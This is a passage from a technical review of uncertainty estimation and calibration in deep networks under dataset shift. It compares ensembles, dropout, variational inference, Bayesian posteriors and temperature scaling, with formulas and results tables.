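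Temperature scaling raised ECE, NLL and the Brier score at every quartile. The single network's median NLL was 0.788 before scaling, worse than the 0.693 it would have scored by predicting 50% for every ad. Raising the temperature moves every prediction towards 50%, and because NLL is a convex function of the scale of the logits, this would have lowered an NLL that started above 0.693. Instead it rose to 0.829, so the fitted temperature was almost certainly below 1. The network must have been slightly underconfident on the clean validation data, so temperature scaling made it more confident, which worsened its overconfidence on the shifted data.

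Variational inference failed completely. Its scores were the same at all three quartiles and close to those of a network that gives every ad a nearly 100% probability of "no click", which would have a Brier score of about 0.5 and an ECE of about 0.25. Such a network's predictions don't depend on its inputs, so scrambling them wouldn't change its scores.

### Unfamiliar text and DNA

The newsgroup classifier correctly labeled about 95.5% of new messages from its own ten groups. Ovadia and colleagues then mixed in either messages from ten other groups or sentences from an unrelated collection, and plotted accuracy against confidence. Most methods had the highest entropy on the unrelated sentences, lower entropy on messages from the other newsgroups, and the lowest on familiar messages. Only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on messages from the other newsgroups, which are the harder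 case because they come from the same source as the familiar ones. It also had by far the best accuracy at a given confidence. Temperature scaling barely raised the entropy on these messages, and both last-layer methods made more confident mistakes than the single network did.

The DNA test is more realistic, because a laboratory that sequences bacteria will sometimes encounter kinds that its classifier was not trained on. The classifier was right about 80% of the time on the ten known classes. When the test set also contained the 60 unknown classes, the ensemble did best, followed by dropout and then temperature scaling. But fewer than 65% of the predictions that the ensemble made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

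This percentage depends on how many unknown sequences the test set contains. Still, a laboratory that acted on every prediction with confidence above 90% in such a mixture would be wrong more than a third of the time, even with the best method.

### Compute and storage

Ovadia and colleagues also list the computing resources each method needs. In the table below, *m* is the amount needed for the whole network, *d* is the amount for its last layer, and *k* is the number of members or random draws. Temperature scaling also requires running *v* validation examples through the network once, and this extra computation is spread over the *n* inputs that follow.

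| Method | Computation per input | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | *m* | *m* |
| Temperature scaling | *m* + *vm*/*n* | *m* |
| Last-layer dropout | *m* + *d*(*k* − 1) | *m* |
| Last-layer variational | *m* + *d*(*k* − 1) | *m* + *d* |
| Monte Carlo dropout | *mk* | *m* |
| Variational inference | *mk* | 2*m* |
| Last-layer Gaussian process | *m* + *z*³ | *m* + *z*² |
| Ensemble | *mk* | *mk* |

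The last-layer Gaussian process summarizes the training data with *z* reference points. It did no better than the other last-layer methods on CIFAR-10, and it was hard to train on ImageNet and Criteo.

Ensembles and dropout have the same formula for computation, but *k* was 128 passes per photograph for dropout and ten for the ensemble, so the ensemble took far less computation to run in these experiments. Dropout would have performed almost as well with five or ten passes, which would have removed that difference. The ensemble does need more storage. The 50-layer ResNet has about 26 million parameters, so ten members need about 260 million.

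Training an ensemble of ten networks also takes ten times as much computation as training one. Ovadia and colleagues give the same computation formulas for training as for prediction, but the one for dropout seems too high, since ordinary dropout training needs only one random pass per example at each step. The ensemble's members can train at the same time on separate machines.

### Small networks and artificial shifts

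The shifts with known labels were all generated by computer, by blurring photographs, rotating digits or randomizing advertising categories. None came from new data collected with a different camera or in a different country or year. In the pneumonia study, the prevalence of the disease and the meaning of the label changed along with the images. Corrupting an image changes neither, so a method that works well on blurred images may still fail at a new hospital.

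The networks were small even for 2019. The newsgroup classifier had a single recurrent layer of 32 units, and the largest network was the 50-layer ResNet. Ovadia and colleagues trained all of them from scratch rather than starting from networks pretrained on a much larger collection of images or text, as later became usual.

The ImageNet results may also depend more on chance than the others. The predictions released with the study's code, *uq benchmark 2019*, come from five independently trained models per method for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Criteo, but from only one for ImageNet. Repeating the ImageNet experiment could easily reverse the order of last-layer dropout and temperature scaling, whose median ECEs differ by 0.001, but is unlikely to close the gap between the ensemble's 75th-percentile ECE of 0.053 and dropout's 0.109.

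## 2019 to 2021: why ensembles help, and the Bayesian comparison

The 2019 comparison ranked the methods but did not explain the ranking. Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference also average many predictions, and both have a Bayesian justification that ensembles of ordinary networks seemed to lack. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) proposed as an explanation that the members of an ensemble are different classifiers, while the random draws of the other methods are variations on a single classifier.

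### Different starts, different classifiers

Every setting of a network's weights has a loss, and researchers picture these losses as a landscape in which training moves downhill. Two runs from different random starts usually end in different valleys with equally low losses. The two networks could still make the same predictions, since swapping two units along with their connections changes the weights but not the predictions. Fort and colleagues therefore compared predictions as well as weights.

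For weights, they used the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For predictions, they used the share of test images on which the top answers differ:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x_n;\theta_1) \neq f(x_n;\theta_2)\bigr]$$

Here *f*(*x*; *θ*) is the top answer of the network with weights *θ*, and the bracket counts 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise.

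Three network architectures trained on CIFAR-10 reached accuracies from 64% to 90%. Snapshots from a single training run had similar weights and mostly made the same predictions. Networks trained from different random initializations had weight vectors at nearly right angles and disagreed much more often. The order of the training images also contributed to the disagreement, but less than the initialization did.

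They then sampled networks around one trained solution in four ways: moving its weights in random directions, applying dropout, and drawing weights from two Gaussians fitted to the weights from the last steps of training, one with the main correlations between weights and one without. They used the Gaussians as a proxy for variational inference, which they did not run.

A poor network will disagree with a good one just by making random mistakes, so they plotted disagreement, divided by the sampled network's error rate, against accuracy. They also worked out two reference cases. Let *a*\* be the accuracy of the original network, *a* that of the other network and *C* the number of categories. If the two networks' answers are unrelated except through the correct label,

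$$d = a^*(1-a) + a(1-a^*) + (1-a^*)(1-a)\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

If the second network is a copy of the first with some of its answers changed at random,

$$d = \frac{(C-1)(a^*-a)}{Ca^*-1}$$

Suppose the original network is right 90% of the time on ten categories. An unrelated network with the same accuracy would disagree with it on about 19% of images. A randomly altered copy would have to drop to 80% accuracy to disagree on even 11%. The networks sampled around one solution followed roughly this pattern, losing accuracy as they became more diverse. Networks trained from new starting points were both accurate and diverse, though less diverse than unrelated networks would be. The gap between the two groups was wider on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

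### Disagreement on corrupted images

To study dataset shift, Fort and colleagues measured how far each member's probabilities *p<sub>m</sub>* are from the ensemble's average *p̄*. The usual form of this measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is

$$\text{JS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p) = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

where *H* is entropy. The right side is the extra uncertainty that averaging adds to the members' own. If overconfident members all agree, it is zero and the ensemble is as overconfident as they are.

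On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the predictions of five networks trained from different initializations differed more from one another than those of five networks sampled from around a single solution, and the gap widened with corruption. The table gives the values for images of house numbers, which are out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs for these networks.

| Source of the five networks | Divergence on house numbers |
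|---|---|
| Different random starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Snapshots from one run | 0.153 |
| Bell curves with correlations | 0.087 |
| Independent bell curves | 0.034 |

The paper describes the result as an average, but its formula doesn't divide by *M*, so the ratios are safer to use than the values. Networks trained from different initializations diverged about 11 times as much as samples from independent Gaussians, the closest stand-in for the variational inference in the 2019 comparison.

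Ensembles also had better accuracy and Brier scores on the corrupted images than sampling around one solution. Sampling around every ensemble member helped further.

This is good evidence that ensembles are more diverse where they do better, but Fort and colleagues did not vary diversity alone. Later results with larger single networks make it less certain how much diversity itself contributes.

### Averaging over all plausible weights

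Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, gave these findings a Bayesian reading. In their view, a prediction should average over every setting of the weights, in proportion to how plausible the training data *D* make it:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Bayesian model averaging averages the predictions of a network's possible parameter settings, weighted by their posterior probability. If settings with 70% of the posterior probability give a scan a 90% chance of pneumonia and the rest give it 20%, the prediction is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%. Ordinary training keeps only one setting. In a large network, many settings can fit the training data yet give different predictions for a new input, and Wilson and Izmailov attribute single networks' overconfidence to discarding these differences.

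Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a neural network, so every method replaces it with an average over a limited number of settings. The usual advice is to draw these settings from something close to the posterior. Wilson and Izmailov argue that a second setting, however plausible, adds almost nothing to the average if it makes the same predictions as the first. If there is only enough computing power for ten settings, they should be ten good networks that make different predictions, as the members of a deep ensemble do. Wilson and Izmailov therefore regard ensembles as a better approximation to Bayesian averaging than the methods the 2019 comparison called Bayesian, which draw their settings from around one solution.

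They checked this on a regression problem with a single input variable, small enough to calculate the average almost exactly. In the gaps between clusters of data, an ensemble of 50 networks was about as uncertain as the exact answer, while variational inference was far too confident. The ensemble quickly got closer to the exact answer as they added networks, but adding random draws to variational inference made almost no difference.

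### MultiSWAG

If ensembles work by covering more of the posterior, also covering the area around each member should help. Wilson and Izmailov's method for this, MultiSWAG, builds on SWAG, which Maddox, Garipov and colleagues had introduced a year earlier in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019). After ordinary training, SWAG keeps updating the weights in large steps so that they move around the low-loss region they have reached. It then fits a multidimensional bell curve to the weights from these steps and draws networks from it.

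MultiSWAG repeats this from *K* random starts. *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) writes the result as an equal mixture:

$$q(w \mid D) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{N}(w;\, \hat\theta_k, \hat\Sigma_k)$$

where *θ̂<sub>k</sub>* is the average of the weights visited in run *k* and *Σ̂<sub>k</sub>* describes their spread.

Wilson and Izmailov tested MultiSWAG with a 20-layer ResNet on the 80 corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 from the 2019 comparison. On heavily blurred images, MultiSWAG had a clearly better NLL than a deep ensemble built from the same number of training runs. On lightly blurred images, its advantage was clear only with few runs. The other corruptions showed similar trends.

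MultiSWAG took as long to train as the ensemble but longer to make predictions. Wilson and Izmailov drew 20 networks from each bell curve, so with five training runs MultiSWAG averaged 100 networks, while the ensemble averaged five. They also tried MultiSWA, which uses only the network at the centre of each bell curve. It takes as long as an ensemble to make predictions and still had a better NLL on the blurred images. But this is weaker support for the Bayesian account, because MultiSWA averages no more networks than an ensemble does, and its individual networks may be better.

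### Combining models or choosing between them

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had described ensembles differently in 2016. They saw Bayesian averaging as a soft way of choosing one model, because it assumes that one of the candidates is true and divides weight among them only until there is enough data to identify it. An ensemble combines the candidates into a more powerful model, so they expected it to do better when none of the candidates is true. They also warned that even exact Bayesian averaging is not guaranteed to be robust to shift.

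A coin shows the difference. Suppose one model says it lands heads 30% of the time and another says 70%, and in 1,000 tosses it lands heads 520 times. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favor of the second model by

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{520-480} \approx 5 \times 10^{14}$$

so Bayesian averaging now predicts heads with a probability of 70%. An equal average of the two models predicts 50%, which is much closer to the truth.

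Wilson and Izmailov accept that some ensembles work like this, but say that deep ensembles do not. The members of a deep ensemble are all the same kind of network, fitted to the same data. In the coin example, each member would be free to pick either model, and after 1,000 tosses they would all pick 70%. With enough data, the members of a deep ensemble should settle on one answer, as the Bayesian average does.

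That answers the objection for unlimited data. With realistic amounts of data, the members still disagree, and the ensemble weights them equally rather than by Bayes' rule. Testing whether its predictions resemble the Bayesian average therefore required computing that average for a real image classifier.

### Sampling the posterior

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample network weights from the posterior. The method treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a surface that is low where the posterior probability is high. Each round gives the particle a random push, follows its path in many small steps and proposes the end point as a sample. An acceptance test then corrects for errors in the simulated path. Given enough time, the share of samples from each region matches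 its posterior probability.

Each small step needs a full pass through the training data, here 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. For their 20-layer ResNet, each sample took 70,248 steps, or about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. They ran three chains of 290 samples, discarded the first 50 of each and kept 720 networks. This took about 61 million passes through the data, compared with 25,000 for the deep ensemble, which had 50 members trained for 500 passes each. They used the method for measurement and do not recommend it for practical use.

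Nobody can prove that such chains have found the whole posterior. By a standard test, the three chains agreed well on about 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10 test images, although some individual weights still differed between chains. One chain's predictions were also nearly as varied as those of all three. This complicates the picture of isolated valleys, because a chain is very unlikely to jump between them. Fort and colleagues had likewise connected separately trained networks by winding paths of low loss along which the predictions changed. The other methods may lack diversity because they stay close to their starting solution, even where a path leads further.

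The table compares the methods by accuracy and by how often their top answers matched those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. SGLD adds random noise to ordinary training steps and averages the networks it passes through. The agreement figure for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo itself compares one chain with the other two.

| | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement, ordinary images | Agreement, corrupted images |
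|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% | 72.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 79.3% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% | 78.0% |

On ordinary images, the Bayesian average had the best accuracy and NLL of the methods in the main comparison, and it also did best on CIFAR-100 and on film reviews. ECE was similar for all the methods except the single network, which was the worst. The ensemble matched the Bayesian average more closely than variational inference did, which supports Wilson and Izmailov on one point.

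On ordinary images, the ensemble and SGLD are about equally close to the Bayesian average. Izmailov and colleagues measure closeness by total variation, which is half the summed absolute difference between two sets of probabilities. Their table gives 0.115 for the ensemble and 0.110 for SGLD, and lower is better. They slightly overstate the ensemble's result when they write that it beat SGLD on this measure.

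On corrupted images, the Bayesian average was six percentage points less accurate than the ensemble. It was no better than a single network, and worse at high severities. Its NLL was poor on most corruptions, while its ECE results were mixed. SGLD was nearly two points more accurate than the ensemble.

So approximating the Bayesian average cannot be what makes ensembles robust, because a far closer approximation is less robust. On the corrupted images, a more elaborate version of SGLD matched the predictions of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo more often than plain SGLD did (80.9% against 78.0%) but was less accurate (76.4% against 78.8%). Wilson and Izmailov, who were both authors of this study, had argued for the Bayesian interpretation a year earlier, so it is hard to attribute the result to hostility toward that view.

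The Bayesian average detected OOD inputs better than the ensemble did, with an AUROC of 0.881 against 0.853 for house numbers and 0.857 against 0.853 for CIFAR-100 images. Its failure was specific to shifted inputs, which the network still has to classify correctly.

### Weights that the training data never test

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced much of the failure to weights that have no effect during training. Their simplest case is MNIST, where the pixels near the edge are black, with value zero, in every training image.

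A unit in the first layer of a fully connected network computes

$$z_j = \phi\left(\sum_i x^i w_{ij} + b_j\right)$$

where *x<sup>i</sup>* is pixel *i*, *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the weight connecting it to unit *j*, *b<sub>j</sub>* is a constant and *φ* is the activation function. If *x<sup>i</sup>* is always zero, *w<sub>ij</sub>* is always multiplied by zero, and its value makes no difference to how well the network fits the data. Write *W*′ for all the other weights. If the prior treats *w<sub>ij</sub>* as independent of them, Bayes' rule gives

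$$p(W', w_{ij} \mid D) \propto p(D \mid W')\,p(W')\,p(w_{ij})$$

The data appear only in the part for *W*′, so the posterior for *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the same as its prior. Each network drawn from the posterior therefore has a new random value for *w<sub>ij</sub>*, drawn from that prior.

Ordinary training, by contrast, usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights that corresponds to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. Since changing this same weight doesn't affect the fit to the training data, the penalty shrinks it towards zero.

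On clean digits, neither value matters. Now add random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the test images, and suppose that 100 edge pixels are always zero in training. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, which is the one used in these experiments, the noise from those pixels changes the input to each first-layer unit by an amount with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100} \times 3 \times 0.1 = 3$$

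In the ordinary network, the change is close to zero. As the value of such a pixel grows, the random weights eventually determine the prediction, regardless of the digit.

In a linear model, averaging over many random weights cancels these disturbances, because the weights are as often negative as positive. This is why Bayesian linear regression is safe. The disturbances don't cancel in a network that uses ReLU, the usual activation function, because ReLU replaces negative values with zero. If two sampled networks receive disturbances of +3 and −3, ReLU turns them into 3 and 0, which average 1.5 instead of 0.

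### Beyond black pixels

Cropping out the black edges would not solve the whole problem, because the argument also applies to any linear combination of pixels that is constant in the training data. Suppose two neighboring pixels always have equal values. The data then determine the sum of their weights but not the difference, which stays as random as it was under the prior. When noise makes the pixels unequal, this random difference affects the predictions.

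Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested this by adding noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. The Bayesian average lost accuracy, but the ordinary network lost hardly any. When the noise was added along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust.

Convolutional networks reuse the same weights across the image, so the relevant combinations are within small patches. Moving a digit sideways changes the patches little, while random noise breaks all the regularities in them. This matches the results, in which Bayesian networks did fairly well on shifted or rotated digits and badly on noisy ones.

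A deep ensemble is safe because it averages ordinary networks in which weight decay has shrunk all the unused weights. Without weight decay, those weights would stay at their random starting values, so the ensemble should lose some of this protection.

Variational inference avoids part of the problem only because its usual form inaccurately treats weights as independent. When the data determine only the sum of two weights, this assumption makes it underestimate how much each weight can vary, and therefore how much the two can differ. The same assumption doesn't help with pixels that are always zero, because variational inference can easily represent a single weight that the data leave unconstrained. The table gives accuracies for a small fully connected network on MNIST.

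| MNIST test images | Ordinary network | Variational inference | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

The results for noise fit the theory well. But variational inference also beat the ordinary network on brightness and stripes, which the theory does not predict. The theory may explain part of why the method did well on MNIST in 2019.

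By the same reasoning, the Bayesian average should also do poorly when training data are scarce, because many combinations of pixels will then be constant by chance. With 50 training digits, it was right 53.4% of the time and the ordinary network 66.4%. With 1,000, both were right about 90% of the time.

### Priors that follow the data

The proposed remedy is to change the prior, so that weights have little randomness in directions the training data never use. For the first layer, it sets

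$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

where *Σ* is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, *α* sets the overall scale, *I* is the identity matrix and *ε* is a small positive number. In a direction where the inputs have variance *σ*², the weights have a prior variance of *ασ*² + *ε*. If the inputs never vary in that direction, only *ε* is left. The prior uses the training images but not their labels.

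With this prior, a convolutional network's accuracy on noisy MNIST digits rose from 32.7% to 58.3%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the network with this prior was the only Bayesian variant that consistently matched deep ensembles on NLL and ECE. The prior barely improved accuracy on MNIST digits with added brightness or fog, which raise the average pixel value. If every pixel rises by *c*, the output of a convolutional filter changes by *c* times the sum of the filter's weights. A second prior, which pushes that sum towards zero, greatly improved accuracy on both corruptions but did not help with Gaussian noise.

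Neither prior solves the problem for every kind of shift. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the Bayesian average with the first prior did worse than a single ordinary network. In another test, ten pixels revealed the label during training but not afterwards. There, a deep ensemble of convolutional networks was right 73.0% of the time, compared with 64.3% for Bayesian averaging with the standard prior and 64.4% with the new one. All these experiments used small networks because the sampling takes so much computation.

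A simpler adjustment is to sharpen the posterior by raising it to the power 1/*T*, with *T* below 1. For a weight that the data don't constrain, this multiplies the prior variance by *T*, so *T* = 0.01 makes its sampled values ten times smaller. Sharpening helped on noisy images, as this would suggest, but it reduced accuracy on MNIST digits with changed brightness or added stripes.

Whether ensembles are Bayesian is still debated. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, credits Wild and colleagues with a more rigorous link between ensembles and variational inference in 2023, but still says that deep ensembles lack the formal justification of traditional Bayesian methods. It also describes the anchored ensembles proposed by Pearce and colleagues. These come closer to Bayesian inference by pulling each member's weights towards its own random draw from the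 prior instead of towards zero. If a pixel is always black in training, nothing opposes that pull, so each member would keep a random weight there. By the reasoning of the 2021 study, anchoring should therefore make an ensemble more sensitive to noise in such pixels.

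## From 2020: recalibrating ensembles and cutting their cost

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared temperature scaling and deep ensembles as alternatives, and rescaled only the single network. Engineers can rescale an ensemble too, and from 2020 onwards researchers found that ensembles often need it. Others looked for ways to get the benefit of many networks with roughly the computing resources of one.

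### Comparing methods at their best temperature

One method can have a better NLL than another simply because its overall level of confidence happens to suit the test data. Fitting a temperature on some held-out labeled data can quickly close that gap.

In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020), Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues therefore scored every method by its NLL at its best temperature. To keep all the training images for training, they split the test set into two halves, fitted the temperature on each half and computed the NLL on the other. They did this for five random splits and averaged the results.

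Some rankings changed. On CIFAR-10, a single network came close to Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference for all but one architecture. On CIFAR-100, deep ensembles moved into first place for two architectures.

The effect was largest with test-time augmentation, which gives each member a different random crop of the image, sometimes mirrored. On ImageNet, this made deep ensembles more accurate but worsened their NLL until they were rescaled. At the best temperature, it improved the NLL of an ensemble of 50 networks from 0.788 to 0.739. A single network averaged over 50 random crops scored 0.805, the same as an ensemble of ten networks that were all given the central crop.

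Ashukha and colleagues also object to ranking methods by how well low confidence identifies their own mistakes. Each classifier makes different mistakes, so each is scored on a different detection task. A classifier that learns to avoid its most obvious errors can get a worse AUROC, because its remaining errors are hard to spot. Comparisons on OOD inputs don't have this problem, since every method is tested on the same inputs.

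### How many networks a method is worth

A difference of 0.02 in NLL is hard to interpret, so Ashukha and colleagues converted scores into numbers of networks. Let *L<sub>m</sub>*(*k*) be the NLL of method *m* at its best temperature when it averages *k* predictions, and *L*<sub>DE</sub>(*l*) the same score for a deep ensemble of *l* networks. The deep ensemble equivalent is the size of the smallest deep ensemble that does at least as well:

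$$\text{DEE}_m(k) = \min\{\, l \ge 1 : L_{\text{DE}}(l) \le L_m(k) \,\}$$

They interpolate between whole numbers, so the answer can be a fraction. For example, ten snapshots from one training run on ImageNet had an NLL of 0.843. Five independent networks did better, at 0.823, so the snapshots were worth fewer than five such networks, and interpolation gives 3.2.

The table shows the equivalents for a VGG network on the two CIFAR datasets and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet.

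| Method | CIFAR-10, 100 predictions | CIFAR-100, 100 predictions | ImageNet, 50 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensembles | 33.8 | 26.8 | 4.2 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 10.5 | 28.2 | not tested |
| Fast geometric ensembling | 5.8 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| SWAG | 4.6 | 5.9 | not tested |
| Variational inference | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Laplace approximation | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.1 | 1.1 | not tested |

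Snapshot ensembles save the weights at the end of each cycle of one long training run, in which the learning rate, the size of the training steps, repeatedly jumps up and then falls to nearly zero. Cyclical SGLD does much the same with added noise. Both can move from one solution to another, while fast geometric ensembling uses short cycles and stays closer to where it started. The last three methods in the table vary a single solution. The Laplace approximation, for example, fits a bell curve around the trained weights, using the curvature of the loss. Even 100 predictions from these methods perform worse than an ensemble of three networks. The ranking in the table agrees well with Fort and colleagues' findings on diversity.

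On the CIFAR datasets, methods that collect snapshots needed a fifth to half as much training as a deep ensemble of equal quality, but they could need up to 25 times as much computation to make predictions.

The measure also depends on how well the reference ensemble was trained. For one wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, about 70 snapshots performed as well as 100 independent networks, and Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the independent networks had not trained long enough.

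All of these results are in-distribution, so a method that matches an ensemble of five networks on clean photographs may not do so on blurred ones. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, for example, beat a deep ensemble on clean CIFAR-10 images but not on corrupted ones. The underlying score also has a correlation above 0.95 with accuracy, so the count is weak evidence about calibration itself.

### Why averaging calibrated networks makes them underconfident

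In the earlier pneumonia example, one of the two classifiers gave every scan the same probability, but the average of two calibrated classifiers can also be underconfident when both are equally informative. Suppose half of the patients have pneumonia, and two networks each use a separate clue that is right 80% of the time. Each network always reports 80% confidence, so each is calibrated.

The two networks agree on 68% of scans, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. When they agree, they are right with probability 0.64/0.68, or 94%, but their average confidence is still 80%. On the other 32% of scans, the average is 50%, which matches the accuracy. The ensemble's ECE is therefore 0.68 × 0.14, or about 0.10, although each network has an ECE of zero. Its NLL is still better than theirs, at 0.43 against 0.50. Averaging lowers the confidence when the networks disagree but doesn't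 raise it when they agree, even though agreement between two independent clues is stronger evidence than either clue alone.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, prove that this happens in general for two categories. Let *y* be 1 if the scan shows pneumonia and 0 if it doesn't, and let *p* be the predicted probability of pneumonia. They define

$$\text{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[(y-p)^2\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[p(1-p)\right]$$

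The first term is the actual squared error, and the second is the squared error the classifier would have if its own probabilities were correct. The difference is zero for a calibrated classifier and tends to be negative for an underconfident one. For an equal average *p̄* of *M* classifiers,

$$\text{DC}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{DC}(p_m) - \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}\left[(p_i-p_j)^2\right]$$

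In the example, both members have a DC of zero, and the ensemble has a DC of −0.058. An ensemble of calibrated members can be calibrated only if they all make the same predictions. The diversity that improves NLL and the Brier score also pushes the ensemble towards underconfidence.

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, reach a similar conclusion from the fact that an ensemble is never more confident than its members are on average. If the members are calibrated on some group of inputs, their average confidence there equals their average accuracy, so the ensemble's confidence can't exceed that accuracy. If the ensemble is more accurate on that group than its members are on average, it must therefore be underconfident there.

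### Averaging first and calibrating afterwards

Rahaman and Thiery tested this on CIFAR-100 with ResNets trained on the full 50,000 images.

| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Ensemble of them | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Single networks, each temperature-scaled | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Ensemble of scaled networks | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.859 | 0.331 |
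| Ensemble, then temperature scaling | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.770 | 0.303 |

The first two rows show the usual result, in which averaging helps because the networks are overconfident. Calibrating each network first more than doubles the ensemble's ECE compared with no calibration. By Wu and Gales's argument, much of that error was unavoidable. If the scaled networks had been perfectly calibrated, their average confidence would have been 70.8%, and an ensemble with 78.4% accuracy would have been underconfident by at least 7.6 percentage points.

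The last row uses the remedy that Rahaman and Thiery propose, which is to average the probabilities first and then fit one temperature to the result. An ensemble has no logits of its own, but the logarithms of its averaged probabilities can take their place:

$$p_k = \frac{\bar p_k^{\,1/T}}{\bar p_1^{\,1/T} + \dots + \bar p_K^{\,1/T}}$$

In the two-clue example, *T* = 0.5 solves the problem completely. It turns 80% into 0.64/0.68 ≈ 94%, the correct probability, and leaves 50% unchanged. In all their experiments, the best temperature for the ensemble was below 1, whereas an overconfident single network needs a temperature above 1.

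They also tried using one temperature for all the members, chosen so that their average would be calibrated. This worked about as well and left each member slightly overconfident. Averaging first is simpler because fitting the temperature doesn't require going back to the members.

Wu and Gales also recommend calibrating the ensemble's output, but with several temperatures. A single temperature either raises confidence everywhere or lowers it everywhere, which may spoil some predictions that were already right, so they divide predictions into regions and fit a temperature for each. For ensembles that mix different architectures, they also fit unequal weights so that weak networks count less than strong ones.

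### The same underconfidence can help under shift

Suppose a shift lowers each network's accuracy in the two-clue example to 65%, while its confidence stays at 80% and the two networks' errors remain independent. Each network then has an ECE of 0.15. The networks agree on 54.5% of scans, and on those their average confidence is 80% and their accuracy is 77.5%. The ensemble's ECE is only about 0.01, because the underconfidence from averaging almost exactly offsets the members' overconfidence.

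If the engineer had corrected the ensemble on familiar scans with *T* = 0.5, the ensemble would report 94% confidence whenever the networks agreed. Its ECE after the shift would be 0.09, which is still better than a single network's, but the correction would have removed most of the protection. This may help explain why Roschewitz and colleagues found in 2025 that calibrating members before averaging worked better under natural shifts. The example assumes that the networks' errors are independent. If both networks made the same mistakes, averaging would change nothing and the ECE would stay at 0.15.

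### Mixup lowers confidence too

Many image classifiers now train on altered copies of their images, and some alterations change the confidence of the network. In mixup, the computer blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion:

$$x' = \gamma x_i + (1-\gamma)x_j, \qquad y' = \gamma y_i + (1-\gamma)y_j$$

where *γ* is a random number between 0 and 1. If *γ* is 0.7, a blend of a cat and a truck has the label "70% cat, 30% truck". Training on such labels discourages the network from ever being certain, and it tends to carry this caution over to ordinary photographs.

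Rahaman and Thiery trained networks on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, where overconfidence is usually severe. Mixup cut a single network's ECE from 0.207 to 0.070. Averaging 30 such networks raised it to 0.139 because the ensemble was underconfident. The next table shows how the ensemble's two scores moved in opposite directions as the number of networks changed.

| Networks trained with mixup | ECE | Brier score | ECE after temperature scaling |
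|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.073 | 0.464 | not reported |
| 4 | 0.124 | 0.440 | 0.034 |
| 8 | 0.134 | 0.435 | 0.030 |
| 15 | 0.139 | 0.432 | 0.032 |

The effect also occurs on the full CIFAR datasets, where averaging 20 models trained with mixup raised ECE for SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout. For dropout on CIFAR-100, ECE rose from 0.049 to 0.091.

They then added Gaussian noise to the test images, using networks trained with mixup on 1,000 images.

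| CIFAR-10 with noise | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 59.4% | 0.066 | 1.237 |
| Ensemble | 64.6% | 0.151 | 1.145 |
| Ensemble, then temperature scaling | 64.6% | 0.017 | 1.059 |

So the claim that ensembles are better calibrated under shift has an exception even on corrupted CIFAR-10, the benchmark that did most to establish it. But this shift was mild. Comparable single networks classified about 66% of clean images correctly, so the noise lowered accuracy by only about seven percentage points. A stronger shift would probably make even these networks overconfident. When Rahaman and Thiery sorted clean test images by their distance from the training images, they found that overconfidence grew with distance whether or not they had used much mixup.

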